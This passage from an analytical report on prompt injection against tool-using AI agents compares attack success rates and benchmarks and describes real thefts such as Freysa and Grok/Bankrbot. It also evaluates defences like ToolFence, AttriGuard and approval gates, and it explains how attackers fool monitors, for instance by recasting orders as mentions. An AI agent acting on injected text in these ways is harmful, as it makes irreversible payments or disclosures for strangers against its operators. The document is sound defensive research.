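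Dziemian and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer between models by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker may therefore be able to develop an attack on a strong model and use it against a weaker one without practising on the target. The sample of 44 is small, but the same pattern held for most of the other models.

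They say their attackers had more information than most real ones. Participants could read the conversation, knew the target call, and could see which tools the agent had already used. A real attacker would have to find out separately what the tools are called or which email to target. They therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

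The rates are an upper bound only in some respects. They include every casual or exploratory attempt, so a skilled attacker with a tested prompt could do much better than the average. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. Most attacks also had to stay hidden from the user, which may not matter to a thief if the payment is immediate, and participants could not spread an attack over several turns. However, the organisers asked vendors to switch off filters that would have blocked some attacks in a commercial product.

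### The same model against a stronger attacker

How persistent an attacker seems in a test also depends on the attacker's skill. In February 2026, Anthropic published several tests of Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the results with extended thinking (which lets the model reason at greater length) and no additional safeguards.

| Setting | Attempts allowed | Success on one attempt | At least one success |
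|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical interface, earlier attacker | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical interface, stronger attacker | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Browser | 10 | 0.29% | 2.06% |

No attack had succeeded against Opus 4.5 on the graphical-interface test, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. Both attackers could make 200 attempts, but against Opus 4.6 the earlier one achieved none of its goals and the stronger one achieved more than three-quarters. A score of zero can therefore mean that the attacker was too weak to find an existing vulnerability.

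If attempts were independent, an attacker who succeeds 17.8% of the time would almost certainly succeed within 25 tries. Yet all 200 attempts failed for about a fifth of the goals, which is further evidence that vulnerability is concentrated in particular scenarios.

Anthropic's safeguards nearly halved the attack success rate for a single attempt, from 17.8% to 9.7%, but cut the rate for 200 attempts by only about a quarter, from 78.6% to 57.1%. A developer who reports only the single-attempt figure will make such a safeguard look more useful than it is for protecting an immediate payment.

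Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the attacker was optimised against Claude, the agent could always find the injection, and the scenarios were simplified. Better models have also replaced the one tested. By July, the automated attacker could beat Opus 5 in only one of 14 scenarios.

### What real attackers lack

Those who find low rates reassuring reply that few criminals know this much about their target, and that repeated attempts are slow and risky. Rate limits, which cap how often an account can use a service, slow down practice. The provider may also close an account that keeps sending attacks. None of the tests described above included bans for failed attacks.

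A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *c* of getting the attacker shut out for good. If attempts are independent, the chance that the attacker succeeds before being shut out is:

`p / (p + (1 − p) × c)`

If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success (*p*) and the attacker is never banned, the attacker eventually succeeds. If 1% of failed attempts lead to a ban, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 17%, and if 10% do, it falls to 2%. Detecting failed attempts can therefore protect an irreversible action, even though detecting a successful one comes too late.

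Bans work less well if the attacker can come back under another name. If each identity has a 2% chance of success, an attacker would need about 50 identities on average. At £10 each, stealing a £9,000 payment would cost about £500. Capping each payment at £100 would make the same attack unprofitable, but it wouldn't deter someone who wants to delete the firm's records or obtain its customer list.

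Rate limits and bans can restrict someone who attacks through the user turn, because that person needs an account. Someone who plants text on a web page doesn't need one, because the agents that read it run on the victims' accounts, and the failed attacks may be scattered among thousands of owners who never discuss them. An attacker can also practise without limits on an open-weight model, although the competition results suggest that attacks developed on weak models often fail on the strongest ones.

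The lack of feedback is a more serious obstacle, but only for some goals. An attacker who plants a command to delete a stranger's files may never learn whether it worked. With a payment or disclosure, the money or data arrives somewhere the attacker controls, so the attacker learns which text worked. That is the main signal a program such as AutoInject needs, although it doesn't show why the other texts failed. By the time the signal arrives, at least one owner has already suffered a loss that may be permanent.

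## Whether the user turn can be trusted

Attackers who work through the user turn are easier to ban than those who plant text on a web page, but they may face weaker defences. Many systems protect an agent from hostile tool observations by comparing its actions with the user's request, so they must assume the request is genuine. Gong and Deng call the user's instruction "the absolute root of trust" in PlanGuard, and CaMeL relies on the same assumption. The assumption fails when the user is attacking the operator, when an honest user pastes in text that an attacker wrote, and when another person or agent speaks in the user's place.

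### Whose authority the attacker uses

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, classify injections by whose authority the attacker borrows. They illustrate indirect injection with a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox:

1. The agent reads a message in which an attacker asks for a payment.
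2. It hands the payment to a second agent that deals with finance, without passing on that the user asked only for a summary.
3. The finance agent calls the payment tool with valid credentials.
4. The payment service can confirm which software is calling but not that a stranger's email caused the call, so it pays.

The agent is a confused deputy, because it uses the user's authority over the money on behalf of a stranger who has none.

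In a direct attack, the user has some authority and tries to exceed it. Surapani and colleagues describe such users as trying to use tools that the operator reserves for itself, or to access data that belongs to someone else. For example, a customer might talk a shop's support agent into refunding £900 when the agent is allowed to refund only £50. This can work only because the agent's credentials allow more than the customer is entitled to. If the refund tool checked each call against the customer's own entitlement, persuading the agent would gain the customer nothing.

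The two kinds of attack therefore need different checks. When a payment follows a stranger's email, the software has to determine whether the user or the stranger caused it. Isolated plans and taint tracking are designed for this. In the refund case, the customer clearly caused the call, so the software has to check whether this customer is allowed £900. The refund tool can do that if it has the customer's identity and the operator's refund rules.

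### How often direct attacks succeed

Studies that compare the two channels disagree about which is more dangerous. The largest comparison comes from a public competition that Gray Swan hosted in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute among the sponsors. It took place before the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants, who could use either channel, made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. The table gives the share of sessions in which they got the agent to break its operator's policy.

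| Type of violation | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a forbidden objective | 7.0% | no figure |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All types | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks produced prohibited actions almost nine times as often as direct attacks. Developers have trained models for years to refuse harmful requests from users, which may explain part of the difference. But participants chose their own channels and texts, and some scenarios may have suited one channel better, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the channel.

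The direct rates are also less reassuring than they look, because participants eventually got every model to commit every type of violation they targeted, through one channel or the other. In one direct attack, a user persuaded a medical assistant over several turns to retrieve and reveal another patient's records, a disclosure the clinic could not have undone.

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, found the opposite order. Their benchmark, BAD-ACTS, has 238 harmful actions in five simulated settings, each with a team of agents sharing the work. The researchers added an instruction to the user's request or put a similar one in a tool's output. In a further test, they replaced one agent with a hostile one that tried to manipulate the others.

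| Model | Order in the user turn | Order in a tool observation | Hostile fellow agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 52.0% | 27.5% | 67.6% |
| Llama 70B | 64.1% | 30.9% | 81.7% |
| Mistral | 57.8% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
| Command-R | 35.7% | 14.0% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 60.0% | 59.4% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3 | 40.6% | 37.6% | 40.1% |

Direct attacks succeeded more often on all six models, but the columns are not strictly comparable. An agent that read the order in a tool observation had to pass it to the agent with the right tool, which added a step where the attack could fail. The middle column excludes one of the five settings because it has no tools. The last column counts an action as a success if a hostile agent achieved it from any position in the team, which in effect gives the attack several tries.

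Whether the direct or indirect attack works better also depends on the setting. In the personal assistant setting, where the agents can make bank transactions, the indirect attack did better on three of the six models. With Qwen3, it succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the direct attack.

Zhang and colleagues designed Agent Security Bench so that the same five attack wordings can go into either the user turn or tool observations, which keeps differences in wording from confusing the comparison. The benchmark also covers poisoned memory and combinations of routes, and its most effective type of attack succeeded 84.3% of the time on average. In both channels, though, the attacker also adds a malicious tool to the agent's toolkit, and the attack succeeds if the agent uses that tool. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about a customer who abuses a shop's own refund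 tool.

An attack's wording, the task and the model's training all affect how often the attack works. Whether it arrives through the user turn or a tool observation doesn't seem to determine the success rate on its own, and an operator can't infer from any of these studies that its own users are a safer source of text than its tools.

### A user who talks an agent out of money

One of the best-documented cases of a user obtaining an irreversible transfer comes from a game built around Freysa, an agent released on 22 November 2024 that controlled a cryptocurrency prize fund (Willison, 2024, *0xfreysa/agent*). Anyone could pay to send it a message, and whoever got it to transfer the fund would keep the money. The system prompt and source code were public. In all, 195 people sent 482 messages.

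The first message cost $10 and the price rose with each one, according to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge*. Most of the fees went into the prize fund, which reached $47,316. By then a message cost $444.36, less than 1% of the prize.

The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* explains that the agent had a function for releasing the prize money if someone convinced it to. The winner persuaded the agent that this function also approved incoming payments, then offered to donate $100. The agent called the function to accept the donation and paid out the fund, though the winner had not ordered it to hand over the money.

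The operator had agreed to give the money to whoever succeeded, so this was not a theft. The agent ran on a model from 2024, and current models might resist the same attack. But one success in 482 messages is a rate of about 0.2%, the same as the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, and it cost the operator the whole fund. The winning message relied on a false statement about what a tool does, much as the attack on the accounts assistant relied on a false account number.

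### Which defences survive a hostile user

Suppose a customer tells a shop's support agent that a £900 television never arrived and that a manager has already approved a full refund. Neither statement is true. The shop lets the agent refund up to £50, and refunds go through immediately. The table shows how the defences from all three views would handle the request.

| Defence | Does it stop the refund? | Why |
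|---|---|---|
| Training the model to rank its instructions | Often | The operator's limit outranks the customer's request, but the model may believe the claim about the manager |
| Screening or marking tool observations | No | The false claims are in the user turn |
| A plan derived from the request | Only if the operator's limit also applies | The customer asked for the refund, so the plan includes it |
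| Taint tracking | No | The software treats the customer's words as trusted |
| A fixed limit on refunds | Yes, if the rule and the code are correct | The result doesn't depend on what the customer says |
| Approval before an irreversible call | Only if the shop's staff give it | A dishonest customer would approve the refund |
| A one-day hold | Only if the shop's staff review the queue | Nobody else has a reason to cancel the refund |

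OpenAI's figure of 0.01% for users who override higher-ranked instructions suggests that training stops most simple attempts. A trained model still can't check whether a manager approved a refund without a tool for doing so.

PlanGuard would do more to help this attack than to stop it. Its planner reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so it never receives the shop's £50 limit and would list a £900 refund as an expected action. When the agent proposed that refund, the software would find an exact match and let it through without further checks. Gong and Deng built PlanGuard for indirect injection and don't claim it handles hostile users, but an operator who installed it for general protection could easily miss this gap.

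AgentVisor, the system that Ying and colleagues propose, is meant to stop direct attacks as well. A second model puts each proposed call through three checks:

- **Suitability:** does the system prompt allow this agent to use this tool?
- **Taint:** does the call serve the user's request?
- **Integrity:** do the arguments match what the user specified?

The refund call passes the first check because the support agent is allowed to use the refund tool and the check doesn't cover the amount. It passes the other two because the customer did ask for £900. In Ying and colleagues' tests, AgentVisor stopped every direct attack, but those attacks tried to make an application do an unrelated language task. None involved a user asking for too much from a permitted tool. Adding the amount to the first check would close this gap, though a language model would still make the decision.

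Taint tracking still gives some protection against a hostile user. In a system such as FIDES, the list of people who may read a piece of data stays the same no matter who asks for it. If a customer asks for another customer's address, the software can refuse because the first customer isn't on the list. Backups also still help, since a shop can restore a deleted file no matter who caused the deletion.

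### Limits tied to the person

A fixed limit is most useful when the tool applies it to the person who has logged in. For the shop, let `u` be that customer, `o` an order and `x` the refund requested. The tool pays only if all three conditions hold:

`owner(o) = u`
`x + refunded(o) ≤ paid(o)`
`x + refunded(u) ≤ £50`

The order must belong to the customer, the refunds on it can't exceed its price, and the customer's refunds over the past 30 days can't exceed £50. A customer whose £900 television really went missing would have to deal with the shop's staff.

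The last condition uses a running total because a cap on each refund would still allow 18 refunds of £50 on the same television.

These rules limit how much a customer can gain by lying, but they can't detect lies. A customer who received a £40 kettle and claims that it never arrived meets all three conditions. Human staff face the same problem, and the shop may decide to accept losses of that size.

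The customer's identity must come from the login system, not the conversation. The 2025 competition included a shopping agent whose instructions stated that the user was 14 and therefore could not legally buy a gun. Some participants got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to attempt the purchase by pretending that a new session had begun or that the session's details had changed. A purchase tool that looked up the customer's age in the account records would have blocked the purchase even if the model was deceived.

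Many tools don't know who the user is, however. Surapani and colleagues examined two common arrangements and found that neither passes this information on:

- In the usual way of securing MCP tools, the access token identifies the software that is calling but not the person who gave the instruction.
- In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, every call runs under a role that belongs to the agent, so the logs can show which agent acted but not for whom.

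Surapani and colleagues also cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems. A refund tool in such a system could cap every refund at £50 but couldn't check that the order belonged to the customer, unless the developer found another way to pass on the customer's identity. They based their assessment on published specifications and documentation, not on tests of working systems, so some operators may already have solved this problem.

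Where the check runs also matters. Software next to the model has access to the whole task, but a call that takes another route will bypass it. A check inside the payment service catches every call, though it may receive only a valid credential and an amount. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both places. For an irreversible call, the check in the payment service is harder to do without, because that service is the last software that can block the call.

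### Honest users who pass on hostile text

Now suppose the user is honest. The finance manager pastes an email about a late invoice into the accounts assistant and asks it to deal with the matter. The email also describes deleting the folder of past invoices as a routine step. This is direct injection by channel, because the email's text arrives in the user turn, but the agent is again a confused deputy, since the attacker is using the manager's permissions.

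Limiting what each person can order gives only partial protection here. The firm lets the finance manager order deletions, so the tool allows this one. If a clerk had pasted the same email, the tool would have blocked the deletion. Tricking the most senior users is therefore the most dangerous for the firm, even though they may be the least likely to attack it themselves.

A plan made from the user's request doesn't help either if the request contains the email. CaMeL normally keeps emails away from its planning model, but here the manager has included one in the request. The model might write the deletion into the plan, and the later checks would then treat the deletion as the manager's own order.

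The obvious remedy is for the software to separate what the user typed from what the user pasted, attached or forwarded, and to treat the pasted, attached or forwarded material like a tool observation. The assistant could still extract the invoice number and the amount due from a forwarded email treated this way. Surapani and colleagues recommend labelling every input with its source.

But people also paste instructions that they want the agent to follow, such as a checklist from a colleague or a request they drafted elsewhere. The software can record that the text was pasted, but not who wrote it or whether the user has read it. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' paper exploits this by running a prompt-writing service. The user pastes the service's prompt as a request, so an agent that treated it as data would do nothing. The firm could ask the user to confirm any irreversible action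 that appears only in pasted text, which would interrupt fewer people than a ban on following pasted instructions.

### When someone else speaks for the user

A login identifies an account, but someone other than its owner may be using it. An intruder in the clerk's session has the same permissions as the clerk, and could therefore pay a genuine invoice twice if no rule prevents it. The firm could require a new login on the clerk's phone before each irreversible call. The July 2026 version of MCP includes a standard way for an agent to start with few permissions and request more when a call needs them.

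An agent shared by several people in a group chat may treat all of them as its owner. Orders from an unverified member worked on all five models that Zhao and colleagues tested. The chat software knows which account sent each message, so the harness could apply that sender's limits to any tool call the message causes. A stranger in the group could then ask the agent questions but couldn't make it spend the owner's money.

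The speaker can also be another agent, as in the theft through Grok and Bankrbot in May 2026. According to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, a Russian news report, Bankrbot's operator, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the service and treats whoever controls the account as the wallet's owner. Grok's X account therefore had a wallet. When Grok decoded the Morse code and posted the result as a public reply, Bankrbot treated the post as an order from the wallet's owner.

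The identity check correctly found that the post came from Grok's account. But Grok posts what strangers ask it to, so the post was no evidence that anyone entitled to the money had ordered a transfer. The wallet's limits also failed, because the attacker could lift them by sending the wallet a membership token.

Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the attacker might keep the rest as a reward for finding the flaw. The Insider relies on another outlet for this, and Attack of the Fanboy reported that the attacker had sold the tokens, so it is unclear how much was recovered. If most of the money came back, the attacker probably chose to return it.

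According to The Insider, Bankr had once blocked orders that came from Grok's replies to prevent this kind of attack, but the latest version of its agent lacked the block. Bankr restored the block after the theft and advised owners of agent-run wallets to turn off orders from replies altogether.

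## Whether authorised actions can be specified

To block unauthorised calls, the software has to identify who made a request, as Bankrbot did in the theft through Grok, and also work out what the request permits. The second step is simple when a clerk asks the accounts assistant to pay a stated sum to a stated account, but many requests leave the agent to find those details.

### Requests that leave the decision open

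Suppose the clerk types "pay the bill" while three invoices are open. A rule that every payment must match an open invoice would allow any of the three, including one the firm is disputing. An attacker could exploit this with an email that makes the disputed invoice look urgent. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) excludes requests like this from the scope of its defence. If payments are irreversible, the firm can avoid the problem by accepting only an invoice number that the clerk has typed, though the agent must then ask for the number when the clerk leaves it out.

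Delegation is harder to deal with. If the clerk says "do what the ticket says" and a stranger can edit the ticket, the stranger can decide what the agent does without tricking it. He et al. excluded such requests, along with attacks that change only the agent's words, and together these exclusions removed only four of AgentDojo's 96 user tasks. Sequeira and Iqbal claim that every user request in AgentDojo leaves the sensitive arguments to untrusted text, as when a user asks the agent to read a file and pay the bill described in it. They seem to count a request as delegation if the file supplies the account number, whereas He et al. are more reluctant to assume that the user accepted whatever number the file contained.

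An agent can't ignore every outside instruction. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a one-time code and tells the agent to enter it on a confirmation page. The agent has to follow that instruction to do what the user wants.

Even a precise request can permit a call with harmful content. Aljumaily and colleagues' strictest monitor allowed a false pressure report because the user had asked for a report. In the data-flow attack on the accounts assistant, the clerk asked for the payment and the amount is right, but the supplier's email contains the attacker's account number. Researchers have proposed several ways to decide whether a call like this is authorised.

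### Rules that developers write

A developer can write the rules in advance. Progent provides a small programming language for stating which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. The accounts firm could write a rule restricting `send_payment` to account numbers in its supplier register. This would stop the data-flow attack, because the attacker's number isn't in the register.

A list of permitted values works less well when the same value is right for one task and wrong for another. In an example from Sequeira and Iqbal, some users ask the agent to email a colleague called Lily. Another user asks it only to delete a calendar event, and an injection makes it email Lily text that the attacker wrote. The agent can't do the legitimate tasks unless the list includes Lily's address, but including it lets the attack succeed. Similarly, a dishonest supplier in the accounts firm's register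 could trick the assistant into paying an invoice that the clerk hadn't chosen.

Progent also suggests having a language model write the rules. But according to Sequeira and Iqbal, a person still has to correct the rules, and the model may read hostile text while writing them.

### Rules learned from past runs

Agent-Sentry learns what an agent normally does, so nobody has to write the rules. It records where each argument in a tool call came from, such as the user's request or an email, and puts each proposed call through up to three checks:

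1. A classifier compares the order of the calls and the sources of their arguments with earlier harmless runs and earlier attacks. It allows the call, blocks it or marks it as uncertain.
2. For uncertain calls, the software checks sensitive values, such as account numbers, against their sources and a list of values from earlier harmless runs.
3. If the call is still uncertain, a language model reads the user's request and a short excerpt of the outside text, then decides.

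In the data-flow attack, the account number is new and comes from an email, so the call would probably reach the language model, which checks whether the number appears in ordinary content or in an instruction. The model might therefore block an email that tells the agent to use a different account, but it would probably allow a realistic fake invoice. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge this weakness.

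They tested two versions of the classifier, one trained by machine learning and one built from simple rules. The table shows how often each defence let a harmless run finish and how often it blocked an attack that had succeeded without a defence. Some columns cover their own benchmark of 5,380 recorded runs, and the others combine AgentDojo with AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks.

| Defence | Own benchmark: harmless runs allowed | Own benchmark: attacks blocked | AgentDojo and AgentDyn: harmless runs allowed | AgentDojo and AgentDyn: attacks blocked |
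|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, trained classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Agent-Sentry, simple rules | 89.3% | 95.3% | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Agent-Sentry, simple rules, tested on the runs used to build them | 99.8% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 94.3% |
| Progent | 69.2% | 97.7% | 93.7% | 88.4% |
| CaMeL | not tested | not tested | 31.0% | 99.3% |

Sequeira and Iqbal's headline figures of 95.1% and 94.3% come from the version of Agent-Sentry that had already been exposed to the test runs. The two rows above that version's row are a better guide to how Agent-Sentry handles new runs. Sequeira and Iqbal set Progent's rules once for each agent, so Progent might do better with rules written for each task.

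Agent-Sentry is also poorly suited to irreversible calls in its current form. Its classifier allows any call that none of its simple rules covers, so an unfamiliar attack could go through without further checks. A firm could reverse that default for payments and deletions. The agent's model also labels the source of each argument, and an injection might make it give a false label. The software catches some false labels by searching for the argument's value in the text the agent has read.

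### Rules derived from the request

ToolFence writes new rules for each request. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate language model reads the user's request and a reviewed description of the tools. It lists the calls the task should need, how often the agent may make each one, and where each argument may come from. An argument can have one of three bindings:

- **Sensitive:** the value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
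- **Derived:** the value must appear in a particular field that a particular tool has returned during this session.
- **Free:** the agent may choose the value.

Ordinary software then allows a call `c` only if it passes every check:

`allow(c) = right stage ∧ right tool ∧ arguments match ∧ uses left > 0`

The symbol ∧ means "and". Outside text can supply a value for a derived argument, but it can't create a new permission. If the agent needs a call that the rules don't cover, another language model reviews it and may add a permission for the current task.

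Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to pay invoice 417. The rules might allow one payment, with the amount from `list_invoices` and the account number from the supplier's email. If a message from someone else supplied a different number, the software would block the payment. But ToolFence's bindings, like CaMeL's labels, record where a value came from and don't check whether it is true. In the data-flow attack, the attacker writes in the supplier's name, so the false number appears to come from the permitted source and the payment goes through. Binding the account number to the firm's register instead would stop this attack.

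The table shows Li and colleagues' results for an agent running Qwen3-max, using attacks prepared in advance.

| Benchmark | Where the attack enters | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, ToolFence | Clean tasks completed, no defence | Clean tasks completed, ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool observations | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| Agent Security Bench | Tool observations and stored memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
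| MCPTox | Descriptions of tools | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Several records read during a long task | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL. But it was not tested against attackers who revise an attack after seeing it blocked, so its result of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo may not hold against them.

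Li and colleagues removed parts of the defence one at a time from an agent running Llama 3.3 70B. Without the argument checks, attack success on Agent Security Bench rose from 5.1% to 24.0%, so checking only which tool was called would have missed many attacks. Without the model that adds permissions, attack success barely changed, but the agent completed only 35.8% of user tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% for the full system and 40.1% with no defence. The initial rules evidently omitted calls that legitimate tasks needed.

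Adding permissions during a task is also risky. In AgentLAB, the attacker spreads text across several records so that a harmful call looks like a necessary step, and the reviewing model may approve it. A firm could let the reviewer add permissions for reading and drafting but not for payments or deletions. Li and colleagues didn't test this.

A separate test of ToolFence checked 285 unauthorised calls against increasingly strict rules. Checking only the tool stopped 31, and the full set of checks stopped 280. The other five came from a single AgentDojo task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence treated the number as authorised because the user had supplied it. Li and colleagues accept that checking the source of a value can't solve this. They also constructed some of the other violations, including repeated payments and calls at the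 wrong stage, so 280 out of 285 doesn't estimate the proportion of real attacks ToolFence would stop.

### Asking what caused the call

AttriGuard and MELON test whether the user's request or the outside text caused the agent to propose a call. They don't need a list of permitted calls to do this.

AttriGuard has the agent choose its next step again after weakening the outside text. The user's request and the agent's earlier actions stay the same, so any change in the proposed call should come mostly from the weakened text. Another language model does the weakening in up to three steps:

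1. It turns structured data, such as text that resembles a tool call, into ordinary sentences.
2. It turns instructions into reported statements. "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent."
3. It weakens claims that an action is necessary.

He and colleagues define the influence that AttriGuard tries to detect as

`CE(c) = log p(c | original text) − log p(c | weakened text)`

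where `p` is the probability that the agent proposes the call `c`. Suppose the email about deleting past invoices makes the agent propose the deletion 90% of the time, but only 1% of the time after weakening. `CE` is then the natural logarithm of 90, or about 4.5. If the agent proposes the supplier's payment 90% of the time in both cases, `CE` is zero.

Commercial models generally don't expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard compares the calls themselves. It blocks a call if the second run doesn't use the same tool, and allows it if the tool and arguments both match. If only the arguments differ, a language model decides whether the call still fits the user's request.

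MELON instead removes the user's request. If the agent proposes the same call anyway, the outside text probably caused it.

Both methods should stop the agent from deleting the invoices, but neither is likely to stop the payment to the false account, because the clerk's request caused the payment and the email supplied only the false account number. With AttriGuard, the weakened email still contains the attacker's number, so the agent would propose the same payment. With MELON, the agent would have no reason to pay anyone once the clerk's request was removed, so the software would find no matching call.

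AttriGuard stopped every prepared attack in He and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, usually with little effect on clean tasks, but Llama 3.3 70B completed about 20% fewer of the travel tasks when using it. These tasks can take up to 18 tool calls, and at each call a harmless difference between the two runs AttriGuard compares can block legitimate work. Agents using AttriGuard took about three times as long as undefended ones.

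The adaptive attacker beat AttriGuard in four of 61 cases with Gemini 2.5, whether it had 200 or 500 attempts per case. MELON's failures rose from 50 cases with 200 attempts to 55 with 500. Every successful attack on AttriGuard aimed to get the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker replaced the order to visit the site with a mention that it had more information, so the visit looked like a reasonable step in the user's task. No money moved in these cases, but the false account number works in a similar way because it also fits what the user asked for. AttriGuard's result therefore doesn't show that it can protect a payment from false facts.

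AttriGuard, Agent-Sentry and ToolFence all leave some difficult decisions to a language model. Shaw had a language model judge every tool call made by an agent running GPT-5.6 Terra. The judge didn't improve security, but only one of 43 attacks had succeeded without a defence, so the test provided little evidence of whether it could stop attacks. By blocking work, it also raised the failure rate for legitimate tasks to 11.5%.

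### When the plan has to change

Critics argue that fixed plans remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. AgentDyn tests this with tasks in software projects, shopping and everyday errands, where the agent has to revise its plan as it works and sometimes follow legitimate instructions from outsiders. Sequeira and Iqbal report that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's open-ended tasks. In their own comparison across AgentDyn and AgentDojo, CaMeL let only 31% of harmless runs finish, though it blocked more attacks than any other defence.

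The wording of a request also affects how much an agent can do under enforcement. Sequeira and Iqbal think that real users are more likely to state an important detail, such as the account to pay, but they offer no survey of how people word their requests. A language model generated the requests in their own benchmark, and most of those requests state such details. When they trained Agent-Sentry on those requests and tested it on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the trained classifier let only 64.4% of harmless runs finish, compared with 96.4% on their benchmark. They attribute the drop partly to requests that left the details to outside text and partly to unfamiliar sequences of calls.

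Defenders of strict enforcement answer that an operator can specify only the irreversible calls exactly and leave most of the other steps unspecified. For instance, the accounts assistant could search emails in any order, as long as every payment matched an invoice and an account in the register.

### When the approval is only in the text

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to this answer. Its agent helps run a computer network. The agent reads tickets, logs and chat messages, and has six simulated tools, one of which changes the configuration of network equipment. A bad change can cause an outage, even if someone can later restore the old configuration.

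The benchmark has 130 scenarios, 80 of which contain attacks. Half of the attacks give blunt orders, while the others cite a false authority, such as a manager's approval or an emergency procedure. In ten other scenarios, the change has real approval, recorded in a separate system that the attacker can't edit. The strictest defence, the policy gate, allows a change only if that record shows an open maintenance window, a request number, and current approval for the same tool, device and change.

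Each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ran every attack once, for a total of 240 runs. The approved changes added 30 runs.

| Defence | Attack runs with an unsafe action | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Warning in the prompt | 25.6% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 18.3% | not tested |
| Second model judges the call | 10.0% | not tested |
| Block every configuration change | 5.0% | 0% |
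| Policy gate | 0% | 100% |

With a warning in the prompt, attacks succeeded 37.8% of the time when they cited a false authority and 13.5% when they gave blunt orders. Blocking every configuration change looked fairly safe in the attack runs, but it also stopped the agent from making approved changes. It still allowed all 12 attacks that asked for a map of the internal network, because reading the map doesn't change the configuration.

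The policy gate's perfect score resulted largely from the test's design. Every attack lacked a valid approval record, and Shayoni and colleagues assume that attackers can't alter those records. When the researchers changed details in the approval records, the gate blocked all 90 mismatches and allowed all ten valid changes, which shows that the code worked as intended. The benchmark also covers only one tool call at a time, so it doesn't test whether an earlier call could corrupt a later one. Even so, the benchmark shows that exact rules for a high-impact call need not prevent legitimate work if the organisation already keeps a reliable record of what it has approved.

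### How far exact rules can go

The defenders' answer depends on the agent having few irreversible calls, and the number varies between agents. The accounts assistant has only two tools that can do permanent damage. But Waghmare and Sufi labelled 115 tools in their collection as irreversible, more than half of those that change anything. A general-purpose agent with dozens of such tools would need far more rules.

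The number of tools matters less than whether anyone can state the correct arguments. A payment has an amount and an account number, which software can compare with the firm's records. An email has a message, and nobody can list every acceptable message in advance. Agent-Sentry's list of known values omits message text and web addresses for this reason. A rule can limit an email to certain recipients, but if one of them is outside the firm, the agent could still send that person information they aren't entitled to see. Exact rules therefore work better for payments than for disclosures, unless the firm also limits what data the agent can send to each recipient.

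Some jobs also require the agent to use data from outsiders, as when a shopping agent chooses between products that other people describe. Even on Sequeira and Iqbal's own benchmark, Agent-Sentry's trained classifier blocked 90.3% of attacks on the shopping agent, compared with 98.7% on the banking agent. The user could approve a shop and a spending limit in advance without choosing the exact product. That would cap the loss, but an attacker could still influence what the agent bought.

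The evidence therefore supports the defenders' answer for calls that an organisation can check against a trustworthy record, such as the accounts firm's supplier register. The assistant can't tell from a supplier's email alone whether the supplier has changed banks, so the firm has to confirm the new account number through contact details it already holds before updating the register.

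## Whether human approval is a sound last check

Each of the three views relies on a person, much as the accounts firm relies on someone to ring the supplier about a changed account number. Developers who train a model to resist injections also train it to ask before it buys something. CaMeL can ask the user when an argument comes from an untrusted source, and rules based on reversibility send irreversible calls to an approval gate, where a person accepts or refuses them. For an immediate payment, that person's decision is the last chance to prevent the loss.

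### What the person needs to see

Suppose the data-flow attack has reached the gate, and the assistant proposes to pay £2,400 to the account in the attacker's email. The clerk can catch this only if the screen shows the account number that the bank will receive. The clerk also needs to know that the number came from an email and differs from the one in the firm's register, because a false account number looks like any other. Requests have to be rare enough for the clerk to read each one. Refusing must not discard much of the assistant's work, since a clerk who would lose an hour of it has a reason to accept a doubtful payment.

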